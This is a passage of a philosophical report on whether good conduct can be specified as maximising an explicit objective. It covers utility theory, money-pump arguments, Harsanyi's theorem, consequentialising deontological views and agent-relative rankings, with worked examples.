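# Can good conduct be specified as maximising an explicit objective?

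## What does it mean to say that someone maximises an objective?

In moral philosophy, a maximising view holds that acting well means making some quantity as large as possible. That quantity is usually happiness, though philosophers have also proposed the satisfaction of desires, or a mixture of goods such as knowledge, friendship and beauty. Opponents reply that good conduct does not depend on any such quantity, or that a decent person would not be thinking about the quantity even if it did. Economists and decision theorists have developed a precise mathematical theory of maximising, and philosophers often use its vocabulary in this debate, though not always carefully.

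Utilitarians, following Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, hold that an act is right if and only if no other act available to the agent would produce a greater balance of pleasure over pain, counting everyone's pleasure and pain equally. Utilitarianism is the best-known form of consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences.

Deontologists, who defend duty-based ethics, hold that some choices are wrong however good their results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), they believe that a person should obey moral norms, not maximise how much people obey them overall. On this view, killing one innocent person is wrong even when it would stop other people from killing two.

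Virtue ethicists begin with character traits such as honesty and benevolence, and with the practical wisdom needed to exercise them. They treat these traits as basic, whereas a utilitarian would define a virtue by its results and a deontologist would define it by the reliable performance of duty.

Only utilitarianism looks like a maximising view. Whether that is right depends on which of several quite different meanings of "maximise" we use.

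### From a ranking to numbers

Malory has promised to take Chris grocery shopping. On the way out, Malory gets a call from Sam, whose pipes have broken and who needs help at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Theory* (2022) uses this case to discuss what makes an act right. If we add a third option, staying in and helping nobody, the case also shows where the numbers in an objective come from.

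Call the set of options open to someone on one occasion a menu. Suppose Malory ranks helping Sam above shopping with Chris, and shopping with Chris above staying in. Now write 3 beside helping Sam, 2 beside shopping and 1 beside staying in. Those numbers form a utility function, which means only that a higher number goes with a higher place in the ranking. The numbers 100, 7 and −4 would do exactly as well. Add the instruction "choose an option with the highest number" and the result is an objective function. (Some objective functions measure something bad, and then the instruction is to choose the lowest.)

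The word "utility" can be misleading here, since it suggests happiness or usefulness and the numbers need not measure either. In *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* (1992), the economist Peter Hammond defends a theory with the structure of classical utilitarianism but does not equate utility with happiness. He defines a person's utility as whatever function ought to be maximised (on average, when chance is involved) by decisions that affect only that person. How far that function depends on happiness or desire is then a further ethical question.

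A ranking of finitely many options can be represented by a utility function, which gives better options higher numbers, if and only if the ranking is complete and transitive (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Decision Theory*, 2015). A ranking is complete if, for any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other. It is transitive if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is at least as good as C.

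The proof is to score each option by the number of options on the menu that it is at least as good as, including itself. Staying in gets 1, shopping gets 2 and helping Sam gets 3. If option A is better than option B, then by transitivity A is at least as good as everything that B is at least as good as. A's score also counts A, which B's score does not, so A scores higher. Without completeness, the options would still get scores, but the scores would rank some pairs that the person had not ranked.

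Both conditions have critics. Critics of completeness question whether a reasonable person must be able to compare teaching two more people to read with enabling two more people to reach the age of sixty. Some economists define preference by what people choose, which guarantees completeness because a person facing two options always takes one of them. Most philosophers understand a preference as a judgement, which a person may not have made. The common compromise, due to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, is to allow gaps as long as they could be filled without contradicting the person's existing preferences.

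A more practical defence of transitivity is the money pump argument. Someone who finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, but strictly prefers A to C would be willing to swap A for B, then B for C, and then pay a small sum to get A back. They would end up with what they started with, but less money. The philosopher Larry Temkin has argued that transitivity can fail when different features stand out in different comparisons, such as speed between one pair of cars, safety between another, and beauty between the third. John Broome replies that how good a fully described option is doesn't depend on what it is compared with, and that if the comparison really changes something, the description should include that change.

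### When the outcome is uncertain

A ranking doesn't show how far apart the options are. The numbers 3, 2, 1 don't imply that shopping with Chris is halfway between the other two options, and this matters when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose floods have closed some roads, so that Malory has a three in four chance of reaching Sam and a one in four chance of turning back, having helped nobody. With the numbers 3, 2, 1, setting out for Sam's averages 2.5, which beats the 2 for shopping. But 100, 99, 1 represents the same ranking, and with those numbers setting out averages about 75, well below the 99 for shopping. Numbers that record only order are called ordinal, and averaging them is meaningless because the option with the higher average can change while the ranking stays the same.

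Frank Ramsey in 1926, and then John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, proposed measuring utility with gambles. We can ask Malory what chance of reaching Sam would make setting out exactly as good as a guaranteed shopping trip with Chris. If the answer is three in four, and we assign 0 to staying in and 1 to helping Sam, then shopping gets ¾. On a scale from 1 to 5, shopping gets 4, which is also three quarters of the way up. These numbers are cardinal, which means that we can choose the zero and the size of the unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, but the relative distances are fixed. The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability.

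This procedure assumes that Malory already judges gambles by their expected utility, which is the very thing a sceptic would question. Von Neumann and Morgenstern closed the gap with a theorem. It starts from a finite set of outcomes and all the gambles that one can build from them, and it asks four things of a person's preferences:

1. Completeness, now for gambles as well as certain outcomes.
2. Transitivity, likewise.
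3. Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
4. Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it remains so when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third thing.

A person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function on the outcomes such that the person ranks gambles by expected utility. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

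The last two axioms, continuity and independence, are the contested ones. Continuity implies that one should accept some tiny risk of death even for a modest gain. People object to this, but they take such a risk when they cross the road to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Independence conflicts with choices many people make in a case that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. People are offered either $2,400 for certain or a draw from a hundred tickets, of which 33 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many take the certain money. If both options then lose the $2,400 that 66 of the tickets would have paid, the choice is between 34 chances in a hundred of $2,400 and 33 chances of $2,500, and many of the same people go for the larger prize. Independence forbids that combination, because the second choice only removes something that both options in the first had in common.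 No utility function on the money prizes can reproduce these choices, yet the people who make them do not seem foolish.

Expected utility theory is still the prevailing account of how to choose rational means to one's ends, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022). The entry lists four standing challenges to the theory: aversion to risk, infinite values, goods with no common measure, and probabilities too vague to put a number on.

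For ethics, the theorem's axioms matter less than the fact that it derives numbers from preferences. A person who has never heard of utility and calculates nothing can satisfy all four axioms and so count as maximising it. The theorem also doesn't restrict what the person cares about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* mentions, as an absurd moral theory, the view that an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas. Someone who held that view could still satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Finally, the theorem gives no way to compare one person's numbers with another's, so anyone who hopes to add Chris's welfare to Sam's needs some other basis for comparing them.

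### Best, or merely unbeaten

Suppose that, in the version of the choice without uncertainty, Malory cannot rank the promise against the emergency. Neither is better, but they do not seem equally good either. Philosophers call such options incomparable. Both are clearly better than staying in. What would maximising mean here?

Maximising can mean choosing a greatest option, which is at least as good as every other option on the menu, or choosing a maximal option, which no other option beats. The two meanings differ exactly when a ranking has gaps. Malory now has two maximal options and no greatest one. If acting rightly means choosing a greatest option, everything Malory can do is wrong, but if it means choosing a maximal option, Malory may go to Sam or to Chris, and only staying in is wrong.

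The philosopher Campbell Brown argues for the second reading in *Consequentialize This* (2011). Suppose a guide promises to show a visitor one of the most impressive sights in Britain, meaning one that nothing surpasses, and takes the visitor to Salisbury Cathedral. The visitor could complain if Stonehenge were more impressive, but the guide has kept the promise if the two sights cannot be compared. Brown concludes that an option that nothing beats is one of the best, and that a maximiser can hardly call it wrong to choose one of the best. That seems right, at least about the ordinary meaning of "best". The distinction makes no difference when a ranking is complete, because the greatest options and the maximal ones are then the same.

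### A standard is not a method

A moral theory might offer an account of what makes acts right and a procedure for deciding what to do. Philosophers now call the first a criterion of rightness and the second a decision procedure. R. Eugene Bales separated the two in *Act-utilitarianism* (1971) to answer the common complaint that nobody could use utilitarianism, since Malory would have to trace the effects of a trip to Sam's on every person for all time, with the water still rising. In a comparison from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the laws of physics determine where a golf ball lands, but golfers do not solve equations before they swing. Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick all denied that people should calculate total happiness before each act.

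Using a criterion as a method can even produce worse results by that criterion. If investments are judged by total return, an investor who buys an index fund and stops thinking about returns may do better than one who chases them. Brown gives the example of falling asleep, which people seldom manage by trying hard.

Some philosophers resist the separation. R. M. Hare thought that the purpose of moral principles is to guide action, and Holly Smith has set out at length the demand that an acceptable principle be usable in making decisions. A consequentialist can reply that the criterion still guides action indirectly, by helping people choose among habits and rules of thumb. This is a good reply to the charge that utilitarianism is unusable, but it means giving up the idea that a good person must think like a utilitarian.

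### Four claims

"Good conduct maximises an objective" could mean at least four things. Here, a "moral verdict" means a judgement that an act is required, permitted or forbidden.

- The representation claim: some function is highest for exactly the acts that are right.
- The explanation claim: acts are right because they maximise that function.
- The specification claim: someone could write the function down before the cases arise, without using moral judgement to fill it in.
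- The guidance claim: a good person deliberates by that function, or is moved by it.

The word "exactly" in the representation claim means that the function must be maximised by every right act and by no wrong act. As Brown points out, every right act maximises the number of integers, but so does every wrong act, because no act can change that number.

One function that does this assigns 1 to an act if it is right in the circumstances and 0 if it is not. As long as every menu contains at least one right act, this function is highest for exactly the right acts, so the representation claim is true. If Malory ought to go to Sam, going to Sam scores 1 and the other two options score 0.

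The explanation claim fails for this function. Going to Sam scores 1 because it is right, and what makes it right is presumably the water coming through Sam's ceiling. Two theories can agree on every verdict while disagreeing about the reasons. Franz Dietrich and Christian List, in *What Matters and How it Matters* (2017), call this the "underdetermination of moral theory by deontic content", where deontic content means the verdicts. They represent a moral theory by which properties of the options matter and how they matter. Brown treats consequentialism as a claim about verdicts alone, not about what explains them, to make its defenders' task as easy as possible. The task is still harder than writing down ones and zeros, because Brown asks for a single ranking of outcomes that yields the right verdicts on every menu. The question of consequentialising is whether each moral theory has such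 a ranking.

The function also fails as a specification, because filling in the ones and zeros for next week's choices requires working out what it will be right to do next week, which is the problem the function was supposed to solve. A less trivial function might exist without anyone being able to write it down. Ernst Zermelo's 1913 theory of chess, for example, implies that each player has an optimal strategy, a best move for every position, but Hammond thought it inconceivable that anyone could find it. Hammond was defending maximising against the charge of crudeness, since a simple ordering can range over immensely complicated consequences. But the more complicated the consequences, the less the existence of an ordering helps a person who has to act.

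As for guidance, Malory goes to Sam's because Sam needs help. A Malory who went in order to score 1 would be an odder and rather worse person. Virtue ethicists make this point most forcefully. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003), an honest person does more than refrain from cheating. Someone who deals honestly because honesty is the best policy, or for fear of being caught, does what an honest person does but for the wrong reasons. Honesty as a trait includes treating "that would be a lie" as a reason in itself.

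The ones and zeros are a trivial objective, and a serious candidate such as total happiness might do much better. Many utilitarians accept the representation and explanation claims for happiness but reject the guidance claim, and this position is consistent. The rest of this report tests the four claims in turn, starting with the reasons to think that acting well is a kind of maximising at all.

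## Why think that acting well is a kind of maximising?

### Preferring the better

The philosopher Philippa Foot rejected utilitarianism, but she admitted that it "tends to haunt" even people who do not believe in it. In *Utilitarianism and the Virtues*, a lecture she published in 1983 and expanded in 1985, she traced this to a "rather simple thought": if one state of affairs is worse than another, nobody can be right to prefer it. On this view, if one action would leave two people dead and another would leave one dead, with everything else the same, it cannot be right to choose the first.

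Foot's thought is about what to prefer, and a theory of right action needs a further step from preferring to doing. With that step added, the argument runs:

1. Some states of affairs are better than others, from a standpoint that favours nobody in particular.
2. It is never right to prefer a worse state of affairs to a better one.
3. It is always permissible to bring about the state of affairs that one ought to prefer.
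4. So it is always permissible to bring about the best state of affairs available.

The conclusion is weaker than utilitarianism. It permits people to bring about the best state of affairs but doesn't require them to, and it leaves open what makes one better than another. It still conflicts with the deontologist's view that killing one innocent person is wrong even when it would prevent two other killings.

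Foot thought the mistake was in premise 1. She agreed that people sometimes compare states of affairs in moral thinking. If rescuers can save either a small group or a large one, benevolence favours saving the large one. But benevolence is only one of the virtues, and justice limits what we may do out of benevolence. On Foot's view, if justice forbids an act, there is no further question about whether the world would be better with that act and its results. She advised readers to get used to finding "simply a blank" where consequentialists see the best state of affairs.

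Samuel Scheffler (1985), in *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues*, gave three reasons to doubt this. People who are not consequentialists seem to understand the question of whether violating someone's rights would produce better results overall, and they often describe moral dilemmas in those terms. The puzzle also remains if we stop talking about states of affairs, because we can still ask how it could be wrong to minimise the number of wrongs. And if the consequentialist's question made sense only to consequentialists, it is hard to see why it would trouble anyone else.

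Scheffler's explanation of the haunting makes a stronger case for maximising than Foot's simple thought does. If someone accepts that a goal is desirable, and one of two options is certain to achieve it better, then it is rational, other things being equal, to take that option. Scheffler calls this maximising rationality, and people rely on it all the time without being consequentialists. Deontologists agree that killing innocent people is objectionable, and that it would be preferable if nobody did it. Yet they forbid killing an innocent person even when doing so would keep the number of such killings as low as possible.

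Deontologists could reply that morality gives each person a separate goal, which is not to kill anyone themselves. Nobody finds it paradoxical when egoists similarly say that people should pursue their own advantage even if fewer people overall will then achieve theirs. Scheffler thinks this reply is not open to most deontologists, because they also want to explain why people should not kill when killing would suit them. That explanation depends on killing being bad from a standpoint wider than the killer's own interests. Scheffler does not conclude that the prohibition is indefensible, since maximising may not be the whole of rationality. But deontologists still owe an account of why maximising does not apply here.

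### What one has most reason to want

Premise 2 also has a problem. The philosopher Jamie Dreier points out that it seems fitting for me to prefer my children's safety to your children's, and for you to prefer the reverse. At least one of us may then be preferring the worse state of affairs, though neither of us is doing anything wrong.

Douglas Portmore, in *Précis*, a summary of the book *Commonsense Consequentialism*, rebuilds the argument to allow for this. Suppose Portmore can either save his own daughter or ensure that a stranger saves a slightly more gifted daughter, who would contribute slightly more good to the world. The second outcome is better, impersonally speaking, but Portmore has more reason to want the first. A parent who did not care more about their own child's life than about such a small gain would be open to moral criticism. The argument is then:

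1. If morality requires someone to do something, that person has decisive reason to do it.
2. If someone has most reason to do something, then of all the worlds they could bring about, they have most reason to want the one in which they do it.
3. So if morality requires someone to do something, they have most reason to want the world in which they do it.

Portmore used to be a utilitarian and gave it up because of premise 1. Utilitarianism would require a parent to sacrifice their child's life for the smallest net gain in impersonal good, and he cannot believe that anyone has decisive reason to do that. He replaces the single ranking of outcomes with an agent-relative ranking, which differs according to who is choosing. Portmore's ranking puts saving his own daughter first, while the stranger's puts saving the other girl first. They no longer share a goal, but each still aims at the outcome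 that ranks highest on their own ranking.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2. Portmore supports it by pointing out that we affect how the world goes through our actions, so choosing an act is also choosing which possible world to make actual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* adds that the aim of an act need not lie in its effects. Someone who runs just for the sake of running still has an end, and it would be odd if they were not permitted to do what best achieves the ends they ought to have.

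Hurley (2017), in *Why Consequentialism's "Compelling Idea" Is Not*, replies that the argument gets its appeal from an ambiguity. Everyone agrees that it is always permissible to do what's best. But this could mean that it is always permissible to take the best *action*, the one with the best reasons behind it, or to bring about the best *outcome*. Suppose that by lying to you I could get two other people to tell the truth, when they would otherwise have told equally damaging lies. I can think that the outcome with one lie is better and still deny that lying to you is the best thing to do. Hurley holds that only the claim about actions is common sense, and that the claim about outcomes is a theory that needs its own defence. That seems right, and it means that deontologists do not start the debate with a paradox to explain away, but it does not show that premise 2 is false.

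Benjamin Sachs has observed that a non-consequentialist can accept Portmore's ranking of outcomes, and agree that people may always do what they have most reason to want, but hold that something else makes their acts right. To rule this out, the consequentialist has to add that the reasons for preferring an outcome explain why the act is right or wrong. Portmore also offers no general theory of what people have reason to want, and suspects that there isn't one. So his argument, if it works, supports the explanation claim but not the specification claim.

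### The price of going in circles

The money pump, which came up earlier as a defence of transitivity, is also the core of a second argument for maximising. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, describe a Mr S., whom a cynical head of department offers a choice of three jobs:

- A: full professor, at $5,000 a year
- B: associate professor, at $5,500
- C: assistant professor, at $6,000

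Mr S. makes three judgements about jobs that each look sensible alone. He prefers job A to job B, and B to C, because in each case the prestige of the higher rank outweighs a small difference in salary. But he prefers C to A, because the difference in salary between those two is big enough to outweigh the difference in rank.

Suppose that Mr S. holds contract A and has ten units of money, and that the head of department charges one unit for every swap. Mr S. pays one unit to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. He now has the contract he started with and only seven units. He still prefers C to A, so the head of department can offer him the same swaps again.

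An obvious objection is that Mr S. should foresee the loss. Johan Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, accepts that foresight defeats the pump in this form. If Mr S. knows about all three offers, he can reason backwards. He would accept the last swap, from B to A, so if he accepted the second, he would end up with A and be three units poorer. He would rather stop at C. So he makes the first swap, refuses the second, and has paid one unit for a job he prefers to the one he had.

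Gustafsson's answer is to put the payment first. Mr S. again holds A, and he knows that the offers will come in this order:

1. Pay one unit, keep A, and hear no more offers.
2. If he refuses that, swap A for B at no charge, and hear no more offers.
3. If he refuses that too, swap A for C at no charge.

At the last offer Mr S. would take C, since he prefers it to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and he would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between A less one unit and B, so he pays as long as he prefers A to B by more than one unit. Yet he could have kept A without paying by refusing all three offers. Foresight no longer protects him. Gustafsson describes a longer version in which he pays more than a million dollars.

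We can now state the argument from consistency:

1. A person who prefers one option to another would give up at least some small thing to have it instead.
2. So, if their preferences go in a circle, there is a possible series of offers, which they know about in advance, in which they choose rationally at each step and pay for something they could have kept for free.
3. Preferences that would lead someone to do this are irrational.
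4. So it is irrational to have preferences that go in a circle.

Someone might object to premise 3 by saying that Mr S. does nothing irrational, since paying at once is sensible given how he will respond to the later offers. Gustafsson agrees, but says he is criticising Mr S.'s preferences, not the payment. Only those preferences stop Mr S. from refusing all three offers.

Another objection is that few of us will ever meet such a head of department. But Davidson and his co-authors also had a simpler argument that doesn't depend on meeting one. They held that a rational choice is a choice of something to which one prefers nothing else on offer, but whichever job Mr S. picks, he prefers another. This argument isn't quite decisive either, because Mr S. could adopt a more lenient rule. Gustafsson considers one that excludes an option only if some rival beats both that option and everything that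 option beats. This rule allows Mr S. to pick any of the three jobs, but he can follow it and still lose money through the original three swaps.

The loss need not be money, so the argument can also be applied to moral preferences. An aid worker might judge that village B needs a shipment of medicine more than village A, that C needs it more than B, and that A needs it more than C. Suppose the shipment is first meant for A, and the worker has to give up one crate each time it is redirected to a village judged needier. After three changes it goes to A after all, with three crates missing. This is a worse result by the worker's own standard, which is to meet the villages' need for medicine.

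Gustafsson thinks similar arguments support most of the axioms of expected utility, including the disputed requirement that a person's ranking cover every pair of options. For continuity, though, he finds only something close to a money pump. If he is right, a consistent person ranks gambles as if maximising the expected value of some function.

The pump gives people a reason to have a ranking but not to have a good one, so it doesn't settle which function they should maximise. Mr S. would be safe from the pump if he always chose by rank, or always by salary. Davidson and his colleagues said they did not expect purely formal conditions to yield any particular values.

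### Harsanyi's theorem

Consistency alone does not tell Malory how to weigh Sam's flooded flat against Chris's shopping. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Mill, Sidgwick and Hare all argued for utilitarianism but took it for granted that one should add up people's welfare. The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, derived the adding from premises that do not mention it:

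1. Each person's preferences among gambles satisfy the axioms of expected utility.
2. The moral ranking of gambles satisfies them too.
3. If everyone finds two gambles equally good, they are morally equally good. If at least one person prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, the first is morally better.

It follows that the moral ranking maximises the expected value of a weighted sum of people's utilities, with a positive weight for each person.

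An example shows where the sum comes from. Sam's utility is 0 if Malory stays in and 1 if Malory spends the whole afternoon on the pipes. Chris's utility is 0 if Malory stays in and 1 for a full shopping trip. For simplicity, we assume that Sam and Chris don't care what happens to each other. Malory, trying to be impartial, judges that shopping with Chris is morally as good as a one in three chance of helping Sam and a two in three chance of staying in. We can therefore use a moral scale that gives staying in 0, shopping 1 and helping Sam 3.

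Then Malory thinks of a compromise: stem the leak and take Chris on a quick trip afterwards. Sam finds this exactly as good as an 80% chance of the whole afternoon, so its utility for Sam is 0.8. Chris finds it as good as a 70% chance of the full trip, so its utility for Chris is 0.7. How good is the compromise morally?

We can find the moral value of the compromise by comparing two gambles. In the first, Malory tosses a coin, carries out the compromise on heads and stays in on tails. This is worth 0.4 to Sam (half of 0.8) and 0.35 to Chris (half of 0.7). In the second, there is a 40% chance that Malory gives Sam the whole afternoon, a 35% chance that he gives it to Chris, and a 25% chance that he stays in. This is also worth 0.4 to Sam and 0.35 to Chris. Since Sam and Chris each find the two gambles equally good, by premise 3 the gambles are morally equal. By premise 2, the moral value of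 the second gamble is 0.4 × 3 + 0.35 × 1 = 1.55. The first gamble must have the same value, and since it gives half a chance of the compromise and half a chance of 0, the compromise is worth 3.1.

That equals 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.7, the weighted sum of Sam's and Chris's utilities, although nobody told Malory to add anything. It is also higher than the 3 for helping Sam all afternoon, so Malory ought to compromise.

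The general proof works the same way. By premise 3, the moral value of a gamble depends only on how good it is for each person. By premises 1 and 2, if we mix two gambles half and half, each person's expected utility is the average of their expected utilities from the two gambles, and the moral value is the average of the two moral values. Mixing the gambles in any other proportion gives averages weighted in that proportion. The only functions with this property are weighted sums, plus a constant that we can set to zero.

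Sam's weight is 3 and Chris's is 1 because Sam has more at stake between 0 and 1 on the scales we chose, not because Sam matters three times as much. Malory has to judge how their stakes compare, since the theorem does not settle it. The theorem even allows weights that favour Sam for no good reason. As the online essay *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* puts it, some people's votes could count for more. Harsanyi had a further argument for equal treatment. He thought an impersonal preference is the one you would have if you had an equal chance of being put in anyone's place. A rational person in that position maximises the average of everyone's utilities, but they must already be able to compare being Sam with being Chris.

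Hammond tries to derive premise 2, that the moral ranking obeys the axioms, from a demand for consistency over time. What someone ought to do at a later stage of a plan should be the same whether we look at that stage alone or as part of the whole plan. Otherwise people will make plans and then abandon them even though nothing unforeseen has happened. By also assuming that only consequences matter and that small changes in probability never make a sudden difference, Hammond can prove that right decisions maximise expected utility. With further conditions about individuals, he derives Harsanyi's sum.

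### A coin toss between two people

Suppose a doctor has one dose of a drug and two patients with equal claims to it. Whoever gets the dose has a utility of 1, and the other has 0. The sum is 1 whichever patient the doctor chooses. If the doctor tosses a coin instead, each patient has an expected utility of ½, and the sum is still 1. Harsanyi's theorem therefore makes all three options equally good. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss is better, because it gives both people a chance.

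The objection is to independence, which is part of premise 2. Giving the first patient the dose for certain is the same as giving it to that patient whether a coin lands heads or tails. Giving it to the second patient is equally good, so independence implies that we can switch to the second patient on tails without making the result better or worse. This seems fine when I'm choosing between two equally good holidays for myself, but when two patients want the same dose and the first gets it for certain, the second can complain about never having had a chance.

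The usual reply is to describe the outcomes more fully. Hammond thinks a broad enough notion of consequence can meet many of the familiar objections to expected utility. In this case, we can distinguish losing a fair toss from being passed over. If being passed over is worth −0.1 instead of 0, the sure gift totals 0.9 and the coin toss still totals 1, so the toss is better.

Without a limit, this trick might rescue any theory from any counterexample. Gustafsson suggests that we treat two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to care about the difference. It plainly can be rational to care about having had a fair chance, so the new description passes this test. But it creates a technical problem, because the theorem requires a ranking of every gamble that we can build from the outcomes, including one in which a patient is *certain* to lose a fair toss, and no such gamble exists.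 Someone also has to decide how bad it is to be passed over before we can add anything up.

### A sum of what?

Amartya Sen, and later John Weymark, accepted the mathematics but questioned its relevance to utilitarianism. The utilities in the theorem are numbers that represent people's preferences among gambles, while a utilitarian wants to add up welfare, meaning how well people's lives go. Sen and Weymark asked why we should think that those numbers measure welfare.

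Suppose we can measure welfare independently, and each person's utility is the square root of their welfare. Such people are cautious and prefer a guaranteed welfare of 36, with a utility of 6, to an even chance of 100 or 0, with an expected utility of 5. Compare two outcomes for a pair of these people, weighting their utilities equally. In the first, one person has a welfare of 100 and the other has 0. In the second, both have 36. Harsanyi's formula ranks the equal outcome higher, because its utilities sum to 12 rather than 10. A traditional utilitarian prefers the unequal outcome, because its total welfare is 100 rather than 72. Harsanyi's premises hold in this example, yet traditional utilitarianism gives the wrong answer by the standard of his formula.

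Hammond defines utility as whatever we ought to maximise when a choice affects only one person, which leaves no such gap. If it is right for people to be cautious on their own behalf, their utilities already reflect that caution. But the sum of these utilities is then a sum of welfare only by definition.

A bolder reply is that there may be no independent measure of welfare. We can often tell that one life is going better than another, but it is much less clear what would make the step from 0 to 36 exactly as big as the step from 36 to 72. If the only thing that settles this is what risks it would be worth taking to gain each step, then a scale based on gambles is the only measure of welfare we have. But Bentham thought that pleasures have intensities and durations, and that these are amounts whether or not anybody gambles on them. For someone who agrees with him, Sen and Weymark's objection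 stands, and the quantities Harsanyi showed how to add up may not be amounts of happiness.

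## Can any moral theory be rewritten as a ranking to be maximised?

Suppose lobotomies would increase total pleasure by freeing people from intellectual discontent and leaving them to enjoy simple bodily pleasures. Bentham's utilitarianism then implies that we ought to perform them. Someone who can't accept this might give up on maximising, or they could keep the instruction to bring about the highest-ranked outcome and change the ranking until it gives verdicts they accept. Philosophers call the second approach consequentialising, and some think it works for every plausible moral theory, including Kant's.

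### The recipe

The name and the basic recipe come from Dreier (1993), in *Structures of normative theories*: take the features of an action that matter according to the theory, and "build them into the consequences". Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, spelled this out and argued that it works for any plausible theory. As an example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the view that acts are right when they accord with God's will, and that God wills us to keep the Ten Commandments. To consequentialise it:

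1. Find the feature that makes acts wrong according to the theory. Here it is breaking a commandment.
2. Count that feature as part of the act's outcome. The outcome of a lie then includes the fact that the person has lied, along with whatever the lie causes.
3. Rank the outcomes by that feature, so that any outcome in which the person breaks a commandment comes below any outcome in which they don't.
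4. Add the instruction to perform an act whose outcome no available alternative outranks.

The new theory has the same verdicts as the old one. Lying and murder are still wrong, but because of how their outcomes rank rather than because they violate God's will.

We usually take an outcome to be what an act causes, so counting the lie itself as part of the outcome may look like cheating. In 1966 Andrew Oldenquist tried to stay close to that usage by dividing acts into smaller parts, so that lying becomes a consequence of speaking in a certain way, and speaking a consequence of certain intentions and movements. Baumann, in *Going Algorithmic*, finds this artificial and prefers Dreier's later suggestion that having lied is a "constitutive" consequence of lying. For example, someone who practises their badminton serve gets fitter and also makes badminton part of their life, which they may value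 for itself. The practice causes the fitness, but it constitutes making badminton part of their life. In this broad sense, an act's outcome is everything that would be the case if the person performed it, including facts about the past. If I promised to return a library book and go to the Caribbean instead, one consequence is that I have broken a promise, even if nobody at the library notices.

### One ranking for each person

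The recipe so far uses a single ranking for everybody, which isn't enough. Abe has made a promise. If he breaks it, Bert and Carl will each keep a similar promise, and if he keeps it, they will both break theirs. Most people think Abe should keep his word, other things being equal. But if broken promises are bad, two are worse than one, so the best outcome seems to be the one in which Abe breaks his.

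Giving broken promises more weight doesn't help, because there are promises on both sides. Suppose Abe can stop two other people from breaking promises only by breaking his own. If each broken promise scores −1, keeping his word scores −2 and breaking it scores −1. If each scores −100, the totals are −200 and −100, so breaking it still scores higher. If Abe's promise counts as much as three of anyone else's, he does better to keep it (−2 against −3). But if Bert can stop Abe from breaking that promise only by breaking one himself, Bert would now have to do it, because −1 is better than −3. Most people think that Bert should keep his word too.

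Mark Schroeder (2007), in *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and ‘Good’*, makes the same point using an example about murder. Franz, Hans and Jens must each refrain from murder, even to prevent the other two from committing one murder each. A single ranking gives this result only if a murder by Franz is worse than one by Hans and one by Jens put together, and a murder by Hans is worse than one by Franz and one by Jens put together. The murders by Franz and Hans would then each be worse than the other, which is impossible.

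The usual solution is an agent-relative ranking, which has already appeared in Portmore's case of the parent who saves their own child. In each person's ranking, let their own broken promises score −3 and other people's −1:

| Outcome | Abe's ranking | Bert's ranking | A bystander's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abe breaks his promise; Bert and Carl keep theirs | −3 | −1 | −1 |
| Abe keeps his promise; Bert and Carl break theirs | −2 | −4 | −2 |

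Abe now ought to keep his word, because the choice is his and so his ranking applies. If the choice were Bert's, Bert's ranking would apply and he should keep his own word. An outcome can be high in Abe's ranking without being good *for* Abe, since keeping the promise may leave him much worse off. Portmore justifies the extra weight on the grounds that people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves, an idea that Bernard Williams defended against utilitarians. Abe should blame himself more for breaking one of his own promises than for letting Bert and Carl break theirs.

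The ranking may also have to change over time. Suppose that by breaking one promise today, Abe can stop himself from breaking two next week. If each broken promise scores −3, breaking today's promise gives a total of −3 and keeping it gives −6, so he ought to break it. Deontologists typically disagree. To match their verdict, we would have to give the extra weight only to a promise that Abe would be breaking at the time of the choice, so next week a different promise would get that weight.

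### Two rankings at once

Most people also think that morality leaves us some freedom. If you have one aspirin and a severe headache, and a stranger has a mild headache, utilitarianism requires you to take the aspirin yourself because that relieves more pain. But surely you may give it away. A single ranking based on amounts of relief could allow both acts only if it ranked them equally. Even then, if your headache were slightly worse, giving the aspirin away would be wrong under that ranking.

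In 1993 Theodore Sider proposed using two rankings. One ranks outcomes by how good they are for everyone, and the other by how good they are for everyone except the person choosing. An act is permissible unless some alternative ranks higher on both. Suppose you could take an aspirin and get 8 units of relief, or give it to a stranger, who would get 3. Taking it ranks higher when everyone counts, by 8 to 3, and giving it away ranks higher when you are left out, by 3 to 0. Neither act ranks higher on both, so you may do either.

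Sider's theory lets people sacrifice themselves but not favour themselves. Suppose you own two opioid tablets and are in moderate pain. You have built up a tolerance, so you would need both. Two strangers are in the same amount of pain and need only one tablet each. If relieving one person counts as 5 units, giving the tablets away produces 10 units overall instead of 5, and 10 for others instead of 0, so the theory requires you to give them away. Many people would say you may keep your own medicine.

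What Portmore calls Schefflerian utilitarianism can allow this. It keeps the ranking for others but replaces the overall ranking with one that counts the agent's own utility ten times:

| Option | Utility for others | Total with the agent's utility counted ten times |
|---|---|---|
| Take the aspirin | 0 | 80 |
| Give the aspirin away | 3 | 3 |
| Take both opioid tablets | 0 | 50 |
| Give both tablets away | 10 | 10 |
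| Keep one tablet and give one away | 5 | 5 |

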